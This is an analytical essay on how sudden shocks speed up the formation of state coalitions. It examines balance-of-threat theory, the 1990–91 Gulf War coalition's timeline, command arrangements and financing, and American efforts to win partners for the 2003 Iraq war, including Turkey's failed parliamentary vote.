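# How sudden shocks speed up coalitions: the Gulf War, Ukraine, Nordic NATO membership and the prospect of an AI-driven power gap

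## What counts as a coalition, and how its speed is measured

A coalition is a group of states that agree to act together on one task, such as reversing an invasion or cutting off an aggressor's trade. States usually combine slowly, over years of talks, and often they don't combine at all. A few groups have formed much faster: the coalition that the United States assembled after Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, the sanctions on Russia that Western governments had been planning since November 2021 and imposed in February 2022, and the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO, the North Atlantic alliance, between 2022 and 2024. Each time, states moved quickly after an invasion, so the shock may explain the speed. Whether it does is important beyond these cases, because one state could also pull far ahead of the others through artificial intelligence (AI), perhaps without an invasion to mark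 when it happened.

### Coalitions and alliances

*Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare* (Weitsman, 2010) distinguishes coalitions from alliances, although news reports use the two words almost interchangeably. A coalition is an ad hoc understanding between states for a specific mission, and it dissolves when the mission ends. An alliance is a lasting agreement, usually a treaty, to cooperate militarily in stated circumstances, and its members expect it to survive any particular war. Weitsman lists six levels of alliance commitment, from a pledge of friendly neutrality, through a pledge to consult, up to unconditional help under a command structure that the allies have planned in advance.

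Coalitions and alliances overlap in practice. After NATO's unhappy experience in the former Yugoslavia, the United States preferred to sign separate agreements with its allies when it went to war, so its coalitions consisted largely of alliance members.

Alliances and ad hoc coalitions are each faster in some ways and slower in others. An alliance enters a war with joint plans, a headquarters and an agreed way of taking decisions. But its members designed those procedures to keep the peace among themselves, and giving everyone a say slows decisions in wartime. Members also won't all feel equally threatened by a given war, and some will worry more about being dragged in than about being abandoned. The World (2023), reporting on research into ad hoc coalitions by Yf Reykers and colleagues, described standing bodies such as the UN and NATO as slow by design because they have to balance the needs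 of all their members. A coalition can leave out the unwilling and fit its command to the job, but it starts without the joint plans, headquarters and procedures that an alliance already has. The forces that gathered in Saudi Arabia in 1990 began with too few experienced staff, no common operating procedures and incompatible communications.

Weitsman's main example of slow alliances is NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999. NATO decides by consensus, so the alliance and national authorities had to approve every target. The allies had approved 51 targets when the bombing began in March, and the list had grown to 976 by June. In between, air crews ran short of new targets. The Pentagon estimated that about 80 percent of the targets they hit in the first month were ones they had already hit.

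This case bears only partly on how fast states combine, because Weitsman was comparing how well two groupings held together in wartime. She offers the Gulf and Kosovo as illustrations, not proof. The two cases also differ in both the form of cooperation and the kind of threat, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Iraq's invasion frightened several of the states that joined against it, while in Kosovo 19 governments faced a humanitarian crisis on which their views differed. An alliance under direct attack might move much faster.

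### Why states combine, and why they wait

The traditional answer to why states combine is balance-of-power theory: they band together against the strongest. The bandwagoning hypothesis has them joining the strongest instead. The American political scientist Stephen Walt (1988), in *Testing theories of alliance formation*, argued that both go wrong by looking only at capabilities. On his balance-of-threat theory, states combine against whichever state threatens them most, and the threat depends on four things:

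- its power;
- how near it is;
- its offensive capability, meaning its means of attacking others;
- the intentions that other governments perceive in it.

"Balancing" in this literature covers arming oneself as well as finding partners.

Walt developed the theory from a study of Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979, which fills much of his *The origins of alliances*, and then tested it on Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan. The theory also explains a case that is hard to explain with the older one. In 1950 the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent, yet most other industrial powers sided with the United States. A year into the war in Ukraine, Walt wrote in *Friends in Need*, in Foreign Affairs, that the Western response to Russia had confirmed the theory again.

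"Confirmed" is perhaps too strong. Walt concedes that the balance of threats would be hard to measure, though he adds that power is hard to measure too. Without an independent measure, researchers risk inferring the threat from the coalition it is supposed to explain. Still, the theory suggests looking for sudden changes in perceived intentions, which can shift in a morning, since geography is fixed and economies and armies usually take years to grow.

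A government may accept that the danger is real and still do nothing, because it will benefit if others stop the aggressor. Each state therefore prefers to leave the work to others, and if they all do so, nobody stops the aggressor. This is the collective action problem. Wolford observes in *The Politics of Military Coalitions* that states often sit out rising threats in the hope that like-minded neighbours will deal with them. He treats coalition-building as a transaction, in which a state considers how much help it needs, what it will offer in return, and whether anyone will accept those terms. Weitsman's conclusion about the Gulf War, that "threat alone is not enough", is compatible with this view. In that war, American lobbying won over governments that had less at stake.

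In *Buying Allies*, Henke (2019) defines the pivotal state as the one that cares most about an operation and its success, and therefore recruits the others and provides most of the money to reward them. France played this role in Mali in 2013, and Australia did so in East Timor. Some of the rewards, which she calls deployment subsidies, cover the costs of taking part, such as transport, equipment and soldiers' allowances. Others are political side deals unrelated to the operation, such as debt relief, a trade agreement or backing for a seat on the UN Security Council. The money goes to states that are willing but poor, states whose participation the pivotal state considers essential, and opportunists that see a chance to bargain.

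The Korean War shows how this haggling can delay a coalition even after an invasion. After North Korea attacked in June 1950, American officials found that many governments either did not regard the war as theirs or could not afford to join it. Congress had also given the officials no legal authority to supply military equipment for this purpose. In August, the State Department drafted a policy of covering contributors' costs, but it became official only in the autumn. Although Colombia's president was fervently anticommunist, the country offered just a frigate in September, and added 1,068 ground troops only after Washington had clarified the reimbursement terms. South Africa joined and later threatened to leave unless it got new jets, which it then bought for $5,447 each instead of the usual $58,000. Henke cautions that payers and recipients both like to keep such deals secret, so her evidence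 is strongest for old wars with open archives.

Most interstate crises and wars involve no coalition. Wolford (2015), in *Why Coalitions?*, found coalitions in about one-quarter of interstate crises from 1946 to 2001 and in 40 percent of interstate wars since 1815. Roughly three-quarters of the coalitions in his crisis data involved no allied states, so a coalition doesn't require a prior treaty. Chiba and Johnson (2019), in *Military Coalitions and Crisis Duration*, applied his coding to a slightly different sample and found 54 coalitions in 255 crises, or 21 percent.

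Among the fast cases, that base rate applies directly only to the Gulf War. Wolford counts a coalition only where two or more states jointly threaten another with military force, which excludes sanctions, arms deliveries and accession to a treaty. Even for the Gulf War, the number of members depends on the definition. Chiba and Johnson's data list 11, while Weitsman reports 38 countries contributing troops and almost 50 helping in some capacity.

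The sample of crises includes only events that made decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, time pressure and an increased probability of fighting. All 255 crises met that test for the governments in dispute, but about four in five drew no coalition. Alarm and urgency among the disputants are evidently not enough to bring in others, though many of these crises may never have alarmed anyone further away.

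### What a shock might change

Here, a shock is a sudden event that many governments see at once and that sharply changes their estimate of a threat. It could speed up a coalition in four ways. All four are hypotheses, and some are easy to challenge with historical cases.

The most direct mechanism is that a shock raises threat estimates. Governments that have disagreed for years about a neighbour's intentions stop disagreeing when it invades. Walt gives the example of Nazi Germany, to which other states responded slowly until events made Hitler's ultimate aims clear. He makes the point in a footnote and with hindsight, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not test it.

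A shock also lets every government see the same event at the same time. Without one, a worried state must persuade the others, and each of them may wait to see what the rest believe. After a public invasion, each government knows that the others have seen it too, so a joint meeting can start with what to do. In Kosovo, by contrast, the crisis worsened by stages. Serbian forces and Kosovar rebels began to clash in February 1998, and NATO started bombing thirteen months later, with its members still divided over aims. The gradual build-up may have had little to do with this delay, though, because NATO also faced no direct attack.

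Opinion at home also matters, because many governments can't send troops or money without parliament's approval. A parliament or a coalition partner in the cabinet can act as a veto player, whose consent the government needs and who can therefore block or delay a decision. Henke notes that pivotal states sometimes have to buy off these veto players. A shock might win them over without payment by making refusal unpopular, but it can also turn the public against taking part. When American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia in 1993, the public pressed for withdrawal, and both the United States and several European governments became warier of sending peacekeepers anywhere.

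Finally, a shock may set a deadline. While a danger grows slowly, another month of talks does little harm, and waiting is the easiest way to find out whether someone else will take on the burden. Delay matters more when an army is advancing on a capital, because help that arrives after the city falls is worth much less. But deadlines don't reliably produce quick agreement. Chiba and Johnson point to the Berlin crisis of 1958, when the Soviet Union set a deadline over the future of West Berlin and the Western powers still needed several rounds of negotiation to agree on a reply.

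An invasion tends to do all four things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them sped up the coalition. Governments may instead move fast because they had already planned, trained and bargained. Only cases where some of these factors are present without the others can show whether speed requires a sudden, visible shock.

### Formation time

Formation time is the number of days from the triggering event to one of three named stages. The first is declaration, when governments say publicly that they will act together. The second is binding commitment, when they have passed the law, ratified the treaty or signed the contract, so that backing out would mean breaking an obligation. The third is working capability, when what they promised is in operation. For example, troops are in position, banks are blocking payments, or crews can fire the missiles.

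There is little established practice for measuring a coalition's speed. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) describes the same gap for bodies like the UN, and proposes measuring how long they take to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out. It tests this approach on the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The scheme also accounts for how precise and how binding the measures are. That seems right, since a vague pledge on day two shouldn't rank above a precise, enforceable one on day ten.

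Which of two groups is faster can depend on whether speed is measured to the announcement, the formal commitment or the arrival of working forces. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state seizes its neighbour's border province on 1 March. Two days later, twelve governments with no treaty between them announce that they will supply the victim with air defences. Their parliaments must approve the money, and the last vote comes on day 45. Manufacturers then build the launchers and instructors train the crews, so the first battery works on day 240. A standing alliance nearby also resolves to guard its own frontier, but its members quarrel over the wording and announce nothing until day 10. Because their treaty already obliges them to help one another, the formal order follows on day 14, and troops who have exercised together for years are in place by day 40. An observer on day five would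 have called the coalition fast and the alliance paralysed, although the alliance's forces were ready 200 days sooner.

Choosing when to start the clock is just as difficult. If officials from the twelve governments had spent the previous autumn drafting the list of equipment, the formation time would still be two days to declaration, and months of earlier work would be credited to the shock. A formation time is therefore of little use without a note of what the governments had done before day zero.

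For most coalitions, nobody has those dates. Chiba and Johnson found that information on when partners began bargaining with one another was "not readily available", partly because governments have reasons to conceal such talks. They did find that in 31 of their 54 cases the coalition entered a crisis already under way. Crises with a coalition lasted 241 days on average, against 120 without, which they attribute to the extra bargaining, first among the partners and then with the adversary. Their adjusted estimate of the difference is larger, at about 284 days. This estimate assumes that the number of neighbouring states affects a crisis's length only by making a coalition more likely, so the direction of the finding is more certain than its size. These figures measure how long the crisis lasted, not how long the coalition took to form, and a coalition that forms in a week can still take most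 of a year to achieve its aims.

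## The Gulf War coalition, August 1990 to January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Within a week the UN Security Council had condemned the attack and imposed sanctions, and American troops were on their way to Saudi Arabia. The war to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait began on 17 January 1991, 168 days after the invasion. The coalition formed much faster to protect Saudi Arabia than to retake Kuwait.

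### From the invasion to the air campaign

Day 0 in this table is the day of the invasion.

| Day | Date | Event | Security Council vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 August 1990 | Resolution 660 condemns the invasion | 14–0, Yemen not voting |
| 4 | 6 August | Resolution 661 imposes economic sanctions | 13–0, Cuba and Yemen abstaining |
| 4 | 6 August | Saudi Arabia asks for American troops | none |
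| 7 | 9 August | Resolution 662 declares Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void | 15–0 |
| 23 | 25 August | Resolution 665 authorises force to stop shipping to and from Iraq | 13–0, two abstentions |
| 54 | 25 September | Resolution 670 confirms that the embargo covers air traffic | 14–1 |
| 119 | 29 November | Resolution 678 authorises force to free Kuwait | 12–2, China abstaining |
| 166 | 15 January 1991 | The deadline in Resolution 678 expires | none |
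| 168 | 17 January | The air campaign begins | none |

*Security Council resolution 660* (1990) demanded that Iraq withdraw immediately and unconditionally to the positions its forces had held on 1 August. The UN Security Council's voting record shows 14 members in favour, none against, no abstentions and Yemen not voting. A British minister's table in Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament, for 15 October 1990 agrees, listing Yemen as absent, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *UN Resolutions* counts one abstention instead. The discrepancy did not affect the result because Yemen had no veto.

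The sanctions imposed on day 4 were the coalition's first binding commitment, because they were mandatory for every UN member. The Soviet Union and China voted for them, according to the UN Security Council's voting record for Resolution 661 (1990). The Council didn't authorise navies to stop ships to enforce the sanctions until day 23.

Troops moved about as fast as the diplomats. On the day of the sanctions vote, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia formally requested American forces, which Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary, had flown to Jeddah to offer. By 9 August the Washington Post had reported that Britain was the first country to join the multinational force. It also reported that Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, had called an Arab summit and wanted an all-Arab force. *Burden-sharing in the Persian Gulf War* (Bennett, Lepgold and Unger, 1994), a study of why states contributed, cites both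 reports.

Other governments took weeks to commit forces. France's defence minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, objected in August that turning the embargo into a blockade would mean going "from peace to war". The Post reported on 20 August that France had authorised force, and in mid-September that France was sending 4,000 more troops. Syria's troops deployed in October, according to Weitsman.

The UN Security Council did not authorise war until day 119. *Resolution 678* (1990) gave Iraq a "pause of goodwill" until 15 January, after which states cooperating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to enforce the earlier resolutions. According to its published text, Cuba and Yemen cast the two votes against. Support had fallen from 14 votes for condemning Iraq to 13 for sanctions and 12 for war. Cuba and Yemen had both supported *Security Council resolution 662* (1990), which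 declared the annexation void, so they evidently disapproved of Iraq's actions but were even more opposed to a war over them.

States needed only part of the 168 days to form the coalition. The pause of goodwill took up 47 days, and the bombing started two days after it ended. Moving the forces also took time, since by the end the coalition had nearly 800,000 troops, over 225 naval vessels and nearly 2,800 fixed-wing aircraft.

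Part of the delay was political, though. Weitsman observes that the partners agreed fairly easily on deterring an attack on Saudi Arabia but found it harder to agree on forcing Iraq out of Kuwait. Newspaper reports from that autumn support this. In October, Arab governments restated that their role was limited, and US senators demanded that President George H. W. Bush ask Congress before going to war. In late November, nearly four months after the invasion, the Post reported that Bush saw Iraq as a nuclear threat. On 13 January, four days before the bombing began, Syria was still describing its part in the force as defensive.

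### What was in place before the invasion

The United States could respond within days because it already had a headquarters for the region. After the Iranian hostage crisis began, American officials set up the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force so that they could send forces abroad at short notice. In 1983 they turned it into a permanent command, US Central Command (CENTCOM), with responsibility for the Middle East. Once the Cold War ended, its commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, began to concentrate on regional threats. CENTCOM had existed for seven years when Iraq invaded, and measuring the coalition's formation time from 2 August leaves out those years.

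The end of the Cold War helped in two other ways. The United States no longer needed as many heavy units in Germany to meet a Soviet attack, and late in 1990 it moved an armoured corps from there to the Gulf. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any of the resolutions, but it voted for the condemnation, the sanctions and the use of force. Forty years earlier, as Henke recounts, Moscow had claimed in a propaganda campaign that the Korean War lacked real international support, and Washington had recruited extra contributors on almost any terms to rebut the claim.

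An identical invasion of Kuwait in 1983 would have frightened the Saudis just as much, but CENTCOM would have been brand new and the Security Council would probably have deadlocked. Some coalition might still have formed, perhaps of the United States, Britain and the Gulf monarchies, but without UN authority, many of the later members would have found it harder to join.

Bush also knew many of the leaders he telephoned, and Weitsman credits him with using those relationships to extend the coalition beyond the states on Iraq's borders. The six Gulf monarchies, including Kuwait, had their own organisation, the Gulf Cooperation Council, and reacted strongly against the invasion.

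All this was preparation for sending an American force, or for diplomacy in general. There is little sign that anyone had prepared this coalition, and its members had to work out how to command it after the troops had begun to land.

### Two commands side by side

Within two weeks of the invasion, the United States and Saudi Arabia had set up a joint directorate of planning. They also created a coordination, communication and integration centre, known as the C3IC, where officers from both sides exchanged information and settled disputes. CENTCOM asked to have its headquarters in the same building as the Saudi Ministry of Defense and Aviation so that the two staffs could work together.

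The partners never appointed a single commander. American and Saudi forces stayed under their own national authorities in two parallel chains of command, linked by the C3IC. Troops from Arab and Islamic countries served under Arab control, and Western countries kept control of Western troops. French land forces, though, were under Saudi operational control, meaning the Saudis could direct what they did in the field, while remaining under French command. Britain gave the United States operational and tactical control of its air and ground forces but kept overall command. Egyptian and Syrian divisions joined the defence later.

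The parallel chains of command probably saved weeks by letting governments send troops before settling whether Syrian soldiers would serve under an American general, or American soldiers under a Saudi prince. Negotiations over those questions might well have failed. Arab leaders could also tell their publics that their soldiers were not serving under Westerners.

Keeping the two halves of the coalition together took continuous effort. American personnel had to take courses on the region's history, customs, religions and laws before they deployed. CENTCOM banned alcohol throughout its area and set a civilian dress code, and officers monitored American forces' broadcasts for anything that might offend. The Saudis let American servicewomen drive if their official duties required it.

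The coalition planned the offensive less jointly. Weitsman describes a planning team with American, British, Egyptian and French representatives, but also reports that Americans did much of the work, with one British officer in the planning cell. When the mission changed from defending Saudi Arabia to attacking, the partners added liaison officers to the C3IC, because armies advancing side by side need much closer contact than armies in defensive positions.

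The coalition fought effectively, but friendly fire was a serious failure. American forces killed as many British soldiers as the Iraqis did, and friendly fire caused nearly a quarter of all American casualties. Weitsman treats friendly fire as a persistent problem of coalition warfare and links it to poor communication between partners. A coalition that improvised its procedures in five months might be especially prone to it. But the American figure includes Americans hit by other Americans, and the haste of building a coalition does not explain those cases well.

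### How many states took part

Henke counts 29 states besides the United States that sent ground troops, or 30 in all. That total falls between the 11 members in the crisis data and Weitsman's 38 contributors of troops. Weitsman's figure also includes the United States and is presumably higher because it counts states that sent only ships, aircraft or their crews.

The coalition is also said to have had 34 or 42 members, but these totals are hard to use unless it is clear whether they include states that sent no soldiers.

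The coalition's members also contributed very unequally. The United States provided about 540,000 troops, or two-thirds of the total. Saudi Arabia sent around 50,000, Britain about 45,000 and Egypt 33,600. The remaining contingents were small, and several mattered mainly as a sign of their countries' support.

### Five explanations of who contributed

Bennett, Lepgold and Unger tried to explain the size of each country's contribution and its form, which could be military, financial or diplomatic. They compared the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Egypt, and tested five hypotheses on each. Three concern pressures from outside the country:

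- **Collective action.** The largest state pays most, because it would benefit even if nobody else helped, and smaller states leave the work to it.
- **Balance of threat.** A state contributes more if the aggressor threatens it more.
- **Alliance dependence.** A state that relies on a protector contributes when the protector asks, for fear of losing the protection. It does so even if it would rather stay out of the war.

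The other two concern what happens inside each country:

- **Public opinion and the government's freedom of action.** Leaders contribute more readily if the public supports it, or if they can ignore the public.
- **Bureaucratic politics.** The contribution is the result of bargaining among officials, whose positions depend partly on the ministries they lead.

Collective action theory explains well why the United States carried a disproportionate share of the effort, but it explains the behaviour of the other five governments poorly. They could have left the job to the Americans, yet all of them contributed. The threat from Iraq helps explain some of these contributions. Egypt, for instance, had more to gain than distant countries from showing Iraq that attacks on neighbours fail.

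Dependence on the United States explained more. Dependent allies made sizeable contributions even where the other explanations predicted small ones. Japan, the clearest example, gave about $10 billion. The theories of threat and of collective action both predicted that it would give little, because Iraq was far away and the United States was going to act whatever Japan did.

Bennett, Lepgold and Unger are cautious about counting this as strong support for the dependence hypothesis. They borrow a distinction between easy cases, in which a theory strongly predicts the outcome, and hard cases, in which it barely does. Success in a hard case supports a theory much more than success in an easy one. Japan was an easy case because it relied so heavily on American protection. A small contribution would have been strong evidence against the hypothesis, but a large one was what the hypothesis predicted.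 They found that none of the six cases could decide between the theories on its own.

Domestic politics did more to explain the form of a contribution. Leaders who depended on the United States but lacked public support for fighting tended to send money instead of troops, as Germany and Japan did. Leaders who had public support, or enough power to act without it, were more willing to send soldiers. The findings on bureaucratic politics fitted the hypothesis, but the evidence was limited, which is unsurprising so soon after a war whose participants had reputations to protect.

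Egypt shows that opinion at home need not be a fixed limit. Few Egyptians objected to helping defend the Saudis, but more objected to fighting fellow Arabs alongside Westerners. Mubarak therefore worked to keep the public behind a decision he had already made. He publicly portrayed Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, as a villain, and he dismissed the commander of his own forces in Saudi Arabia for taking too soft a line on Iraq.

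The combined account persuasively explains contributions as a response to outside pressure, with domestic politics shaping how much leaders could give and in what form. But all six countries in the comparison contributed, so it can't show why other states stayed out. It also leaves out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the two countries in the greatest danger, along with Syria and Turkey, which border Iraq. Testing the threat hypothesis with Japan but without Saudi Arabia probably understates how much threat mattered.

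### Who paid for the war

The US Office of Management and Budget estimated the incremental cost of the operation to the United States at $61.1 billion. An incremental cost is the extra spending that an operation causes, such as fuel, transport and ammunition, and it leaves out what the government would have spent on its forces anyway. By September 1992 other countries had contributed almost $54 billion towards this sum. Weitsman reproduces the figures from the US Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress:

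| Contributor | Pledged ($bn) | Delivered ($bn) | Share of the total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 16.8 | 16.9 | 31% |
| Kuwait | 16.1 | 16.1 | 30% |
| Japan | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19% |
| Germany | 6.6 | 6.5 | 12% |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.1 | 4.1 | 8% |
| South Korea | 0.4 | 0.3 | under 1% |
| Eight others | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 1% |
| **Total** | **54.0** | **53.7** | |

Foreign governments covered about 88 percent of the estimated extra cost. Nearly all of them paid what they had promised, which is unusual, and about nine-tenths of their contributions came in cash.

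Two groups of countries provided almost all the money. The three Gulf monarchies, which Iraq had invaded or might have invaded next, gave 69 percent. Japan and Germany, rich allies of the United States that sent little or no combat force, gave 31 percent. The threat from Iraq is enough to explain the Gulf states' contributions, but not those of Japan and Germany. Weitsman cites an analysis by Katsuaki Terasawa and William Gates, who argue that intense American lobbying made Japan and Germany pay more than they stood to gain.

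The United States still bore a disproportionate burden, though it paid only about an eighth of the incremental cost. Its taxpayers had bought the aircraft, ships and tanks over the previous decades, and its soldiers took most of the risk.

Most of the money also came late. Of the $54 billion in pledges, the auditors list $9.7 billion under 1990 and $44.3 billion under 1991. The United States had already sent forces when its officials began a fundraising tour in early September, about 34 days after the invasion. By mid-September, American critics were complaining in the press that West Germany and Japan weren't paying enough.

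### What the recipients got

Washington also sent money to states it wanted in the coalition. Henke estimates that the United States collected more than $16 billion to distribute to coalition members. Her figures suggest that this money was part of the $54 billion, while Weitsman counts economic aid to affected countries separately. If Henke is right, donors offset less of the American bill than the usual comparison of $54 billion with $61 billion implies.

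Bush wanted as many Arab and Muslim members as possible, above all Egypt and Iraq's neighbours Syria, Jordan and Turkey, because many Arabs saw an American army in the Middle East as a return of Western colonialism. International support also helped him with Congress, where the Republican right and much of the Democratic left, with the Vietnam War still in mind, doubted that the United States should fight or could afford to. James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, said in a 1993 interview, "We got around the Congress politically by going to the UN". He added that they had done it economically with the "tin cup", meaning the collection of money from other governments.

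Egypt sent 33,600 troops, and the United States cancelled $7.1 billion of its debt. Egypt also received a loan of $372 million from the International Monetary Fund, despite its history of ignoring the Fund's conditions. In May 1991, after the war, American lobbying helped persuade the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments, to forgive half of another $20 billion that Egypt owed.

Syria collected roughly $2.2 billion. It also got the United States to ease sanctions that Washington had imposed over its support for terrorism.

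Turkey was valuable to the coalition because of its location. Iraq exported oil through Turkish territory, so the embargo could not work properly without Turkey's cooperation, and the United States also wanted to use Turkish bases and airspace. In return, Washington offered direct aid of $8.3 billion and military equipment worth another $8 billion. The package also included a new textile export agreement and free oil, which the Gulf states would supply.

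Jordan never openly joined the coalition. King Hussein risked an uprising if he sided with the United States. He received about $1 billion for "implicit cooperation", in the words of an American document.

### Whether the payments bought the coalition

Earlier scholars often interpreted payments like these as disguised coercion, in which a powerful state pressures weaker ones to take part and pays them to make it less humiliating. Henke cites a later book by Bennett, Lepgold and Unger as an example of this view. She herself treats the payments more like a purchase. The states Washington most needed could hold out for better terms, and judging by the sums, they probably did. Weitsman gives threat a larger role, calling the danger from Iraq instrumental in forming the coalition but not sufficient by itself.

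"Coercion" is a poor description of how the United States won the support of states that received aid. A coerced state gives something up to avoid harm, whereas Turkey was offered more than $16 billion in aid and arms. The Turkish parliament also rejected a deployment of American troops in 2003 despite another large offer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Ankara had no choice. The case for pressure is stronger for Japan and Germany, which depended on American protection and faced public criticism from Washington, but they were funding the coalition rather than receiving aid.

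It is harder to say whether threat or money brought in the recipients, because all of them had their own reasons to oppose Iraq. Kuwaiti refugees were gathering in Cairo, and Egypt had already been quarrelling with Iraq over the treatment of Egyptian workers in Iraq. Many in the Egyptian elite also saw a chance to regain influence in the Arab world after years of isolation over the Camp David Accords with Israel. A Washington Post headline in November 1990 gave Mubarak's motives as anger at Saddam and financial need, but separating the two would require a very good source inside his office.

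The dates slightly weaken the case that Egypt joined for debt relief. Egypt had taken a side by day 7, when Mubarak had already called his summit and proposed an Arab force. The Post reported Bush's decision to cancel Egypt's $7.1 billion debt on 1 September, day 30. Henke herself calls Egypt a relatively easy recruit and says the debt relief made joining more attractive. But someone may have hinted at debt relief in the first week, or Mubarak may have expected it, since rich governments usually reward indebted ones that help them.

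Some of what Turkey received was arguably compensation, since enforcing the embargo cost Iraq's neighbours trade and oil revenue. Henke admits that it can be hard to distinguish a deployment subsidy from a side deal. The free oil looks like compensation because Turkey had just cut off an oil pipeline, while the textile agreement looks more like a side deal.

Neither threat nor money explains Jordan well. It borders Iraq, so on threat alone it should have been among the keenest members, and the money didn't bring it in openly either. The king stayed out because he feared his own public. Syria joined, took the money and kept calling its role defensive, so the payments may have bought its presence but not much enthusiasm for the attack.

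Payments and threat therefore seem to have played different roles at different times. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Britain committed within a week, before American officials had begun their tour to raise money, and the threat and the forces already available are enough to explain why. Money mattered more for what came next. It helped to close Iraq's pipeline through Turkey, brought more Arab members into the force, and gave the administration an answer to the complaint in Congress about cost. The coalition needed these things much more to go to war in January than to protect Saudi Arabia in August.

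## Iraq 2003 and Crimea 2014: slow or partial coalitions

In 2003 the United States went to war with Iraq again, and again offered money to reluctant partners. The main difference from 1990 was that Iraq had not invaded another country. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, and other governments responded weakly or late. Much else differed between these cases, so the comparisons are imperfect, but history offers few closer examples with either the shock or the payments missing.

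### The search for partners in 2002 and 2003

No attack set off the Iraq war of 2003, so there is no obvious date from which to time the coalition. In *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress on the dealings with Turkey, Migdalovitz (2003) dates the American campaign for Turkish support to the middle of 2002. On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to disarm or "face serious consequences". This was vaguer than the 1990 resolution, which authorised "all necessary means". France and several other members that voted for Resolution 1441 held that a war would need a further decision.

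The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution in late February 2003. They could not find the nine votes they needed, France said it would veto it, and they withdrew the draft on 17 March. That evening, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the war began on 19 March (Copson 2003, *Iraq War*).

The 2003 coalition was narrower than the Gulf War coalition but not obviously slower. The Iraq War began 131 days after Resolution 1441, while the 1991 air campaign began 168 days after the invasion of Kuwait. France, Egypt and Syria, which had all sent troops the first time, stayed out. The start date probably owed more to American logistics than to diplomacy. Two weeks before the war, as the build-up in the Gulf continued, Copson and Gallis (2003) reported in an earlier edition of *Iraq War* that analysts already expected it in mid-March.

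Henke counts 48 nations that offered political, military or logistical support in March 2003, and 38 that sent ground troops at some point between 2003 and 2011. Both totals overstate the size of the coalition that started the war. The invading army was almost entirely American and British, with small Australian and Polish contingents. Most of the other countries that sent troops did so later, to help occupy Iraq.

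In 1991 foreign governments covered most of the extra cost of the Gulf War, but in 2003 the United States had no such donors and paid its partners itself. Henke estimates that it spent about $1.5 billion on reimbursing them from 2003 to 2006, or roughly $17,000 per foreign soldier per year. Poland had received just under $1 billion by March 2007 for leading a multinational division, and passed some of this on to the countries under its command. It also hoped for an American missile shield and easier visas. Bulgaria had lobbied for years to have the US Commerce Department classify it as a market economy, and the department did so three weeks before the invasion.

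Poland and Bulgaria had little to fear from Iraq, but they wanted things that Washington could grant. So a rich and determined state can recruit members without a shock, at least among governments that want something from it. The United States mostly gained small contingents this way, and few of them arrived in time for the invasion.

### The Turkish parliament's vote

Turkey was the partner the United States most wanted. American commanders planned to send an infantry division through Turkey to attack Iraq from the north while the main force came up from Kuwait. They first asked to station more than 80,000 troops in Turkey, and Turkey offered to accept 15,000. After months of bargaining, the Turkish government asked parliament to admit 62,000 troops, 255 warplanes and 65 helicopters for six months.

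In return, according to Henke, Washington offered Turkey either a $4 billion grant or a $34 billion loan at about half the interest rate it was then paying. It also offered $2 billion in military aid, $1 billion worth of oil from allies in the region, and better access to the American market for Turkish textiles. Migdalovitz agrees on the $4 billion and the military aid but says Turkey could have used the grant to support $24 billion in guaranteed loans. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, put the loans at up to $30 billion. The figures may differ because the two governments never concluded the agreement.

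Turkey's parliament voted on 1 March 2003 on a motion to allow U.S. troops into the country. The vote was 264 in favour and about 250 against, with 19 abstentions, and the first reports said that the motion had passed, according to DW's *Turkish Parliament Refuses to Allow U.S. Troops In* (2003). But it needed a majority of the 533 members present, which was 267, so it failed by three votes. The governing Justice and Development Party (AKP) held 363 of the 550 seats and had allowed its members a free vote, and 99 of them voted no. Three ministers voted against the motion, although the cabinet had sent it to parliament unanimously.

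Turkey had few of the reasons to join the coalition that an invasion might have given it. Its military did not regard Saddam Hussein as a threat. Its leaders were more afraid of the war itself, because it might create an independent Kurdish state in northern Iraq and revive Kurdish separatism at home. A Pew survey in November 2002 found that Turks opposed letting American forces use their bases by 83 percent to 13. By the time of the vote, Turkey's ambassador in Washington put opposition to the war at 95 percent, and more than 50,000 protesters gathered outside parliament.

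The trouble at the UN also made the vote harder to win. President Ahmet Necdet Sezer, a former chief judge, argued that Turkey's constitution allowed foreign troops only with "international legitimacy", and that this required a new resolution authorising force. The Security Council had passed such a resolution in 1990.

Turkey also faced no believable deadline. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that Washington kept extending its deadlines, so Ankara didn't realise until the last minute that the Americans were serious. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq US Turkey Relations* cites experts who said Turkish lawmakers thought that delaying could prevent the war or gain them billions more in aid. Yasar Yakis, the foreign minister at the time, later admitted that the government had expected long negotiations to improve its bargaining position, and called this a "very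 serious strategic mistake". The Americans had meanwhile moved on to other plans. In August 1990, by contrast, no government could have thought that stalling would prevent the invasion of Kuwait, because Iraq had already invaded.

Turkey's vote is weak evidence that money can't replace a threat, because three more votes would have passed the motion and made Turkey a standard example of payment working. *A Government Devoid of Strong Leadership* (2021) blames weak leadership instead, and a good deal of evidence supports this. Recep Tayyip Erdogan led the AKP but couldn't become prime minister until two weeks after the vote, because a conviction had barred him from parliament. Abdullah Gul, the prime minister at the time, was a reluctant advocate. The army voiced no support until the motion had failed, when its chief endorsed the government's reasoning. Some members of parliament then said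 they would change their votes if they had another chance.

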